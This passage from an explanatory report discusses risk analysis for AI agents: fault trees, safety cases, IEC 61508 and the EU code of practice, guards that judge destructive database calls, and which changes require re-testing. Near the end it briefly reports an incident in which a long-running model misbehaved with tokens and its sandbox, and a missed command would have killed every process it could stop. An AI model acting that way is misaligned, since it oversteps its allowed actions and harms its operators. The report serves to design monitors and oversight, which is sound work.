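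OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, mentions neither FTA nor FMEA. It describes estimating the probability and severity of harm for most of its risk categories, but OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mylius found in 2025 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The companies may use such methods without saying so.

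An operator could not reuse OpenAI's limits, because the framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. A shop losing its order history is far less severe.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

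For the coding agent, the top claim would be that it may write to the production database at up to 10,000 actions a week. Each branch of the fault tree would have its own claim below that, with test results as evidence and its assumptions stated, including that the test calls resemble real ones. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim instead of the general conclusion.

Touzet and colleagues warn against substituting a safety case for risk analysis, because a safety case need not explore every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want the safety case to draw on explicit risk models. Mylius similarly argues that nobody can have high confidence in a safety case if the search for hazards behind it was unsystematic. Both points apply to the coding agent, whose fault tree at first had no branch for good copies that expire.

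### What standards and regulators ask for

Among existing standards, IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, comes closest to providing a risk budget. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range for dangerous failures, and lists both FTA and FMEA among its techniques. If a protection has to act less than once a year, SIL 1 allows it to fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter. A guard that missed slightly under 1% of dangerous calls would fall within SIL 2.

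In the pilot, however, a destructive call arrives about once a week, and for demands that frequent the standard measures dangerous failures per hour. One miss in 100 weeks is about 6 failures per 100,000 hours, while even SIL 1 requires fewer than 1. The comparison is rough because the numerical targets are meant mainly for random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods instead, and few of them suit a trained model. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

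A companion document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), covers AI in safety functions and sorts AI technology into three groups. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to the first group, can apply them to the second only with extra measures, and know of no set of measures that would be enough for the third. A judge built on a large language model is hard to place in the first group. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements.

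The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is closer to the subject, but it is for developers of the most capable models, who can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It does not cover a company that merely gives an agent access to its database. Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls for risk modelling. Developers also have to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. OpenAI's framework, written partly to satisfy the code, has risk tiers, safety margins, and a written justification for accepting the remaining risks.

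An operator who wants a numerical gate for an agent currently has to choose the number. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a plan to develop good practice with companies. That work could later inform formal standards, though the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

### Changes that reopen the analysis

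A gate decision applies to the system that the operator tested. OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid, and an operator can do the same. The tree helps to show how much work each change requires:

| Change | What it may alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model or prompt | How often it proposes destructive calls, and in what form | Ordinary actions, then dangerous calls in the new form |
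| Judge's model or the guard's policy | Misses and false alarms | Dangerous and harmless calls through the whole guard |
| New tool or credential | The branches themselves | The analysis, then the affected tests |
| New source of text, such as public support tickets | The share of calls that attackers cause | Attack tests |
| More users or actions | The tolerable rate per action | The budget |

A new tool is the most disruptive of these changes because it can create a route to the top event that no existing test covers. A new judge doesn't change the fault tree's structure, and a company that has automated its tests of dangerous calls can rerun them overnight. It should withhold some of those calls from whoever tunes the guard, or the guard may improve only on the calls used to tune it.

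OpenAI uses similar triggers for updating a model's risk report under the EU code, including further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, and serious incidents. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether an update is due. Regular reviews are useful because some changes, such as a new kind of attack, happen outside the system and don't change its settings.

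OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the long-running model after the token and sandbox episodes. Before reopening it, the company built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. Under the fault tree handbook's No Miracles Rule, an analyst should score that command as if it had run.

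People forget to report small changes, so the harness should enforce the conditions itself. It can record the approved combination of model version, prompt, tools and guard policy, and compare it with the running configuration at the start of each session. If anything differs, the agent goes back to read-only access until somebody has repeated the tests.
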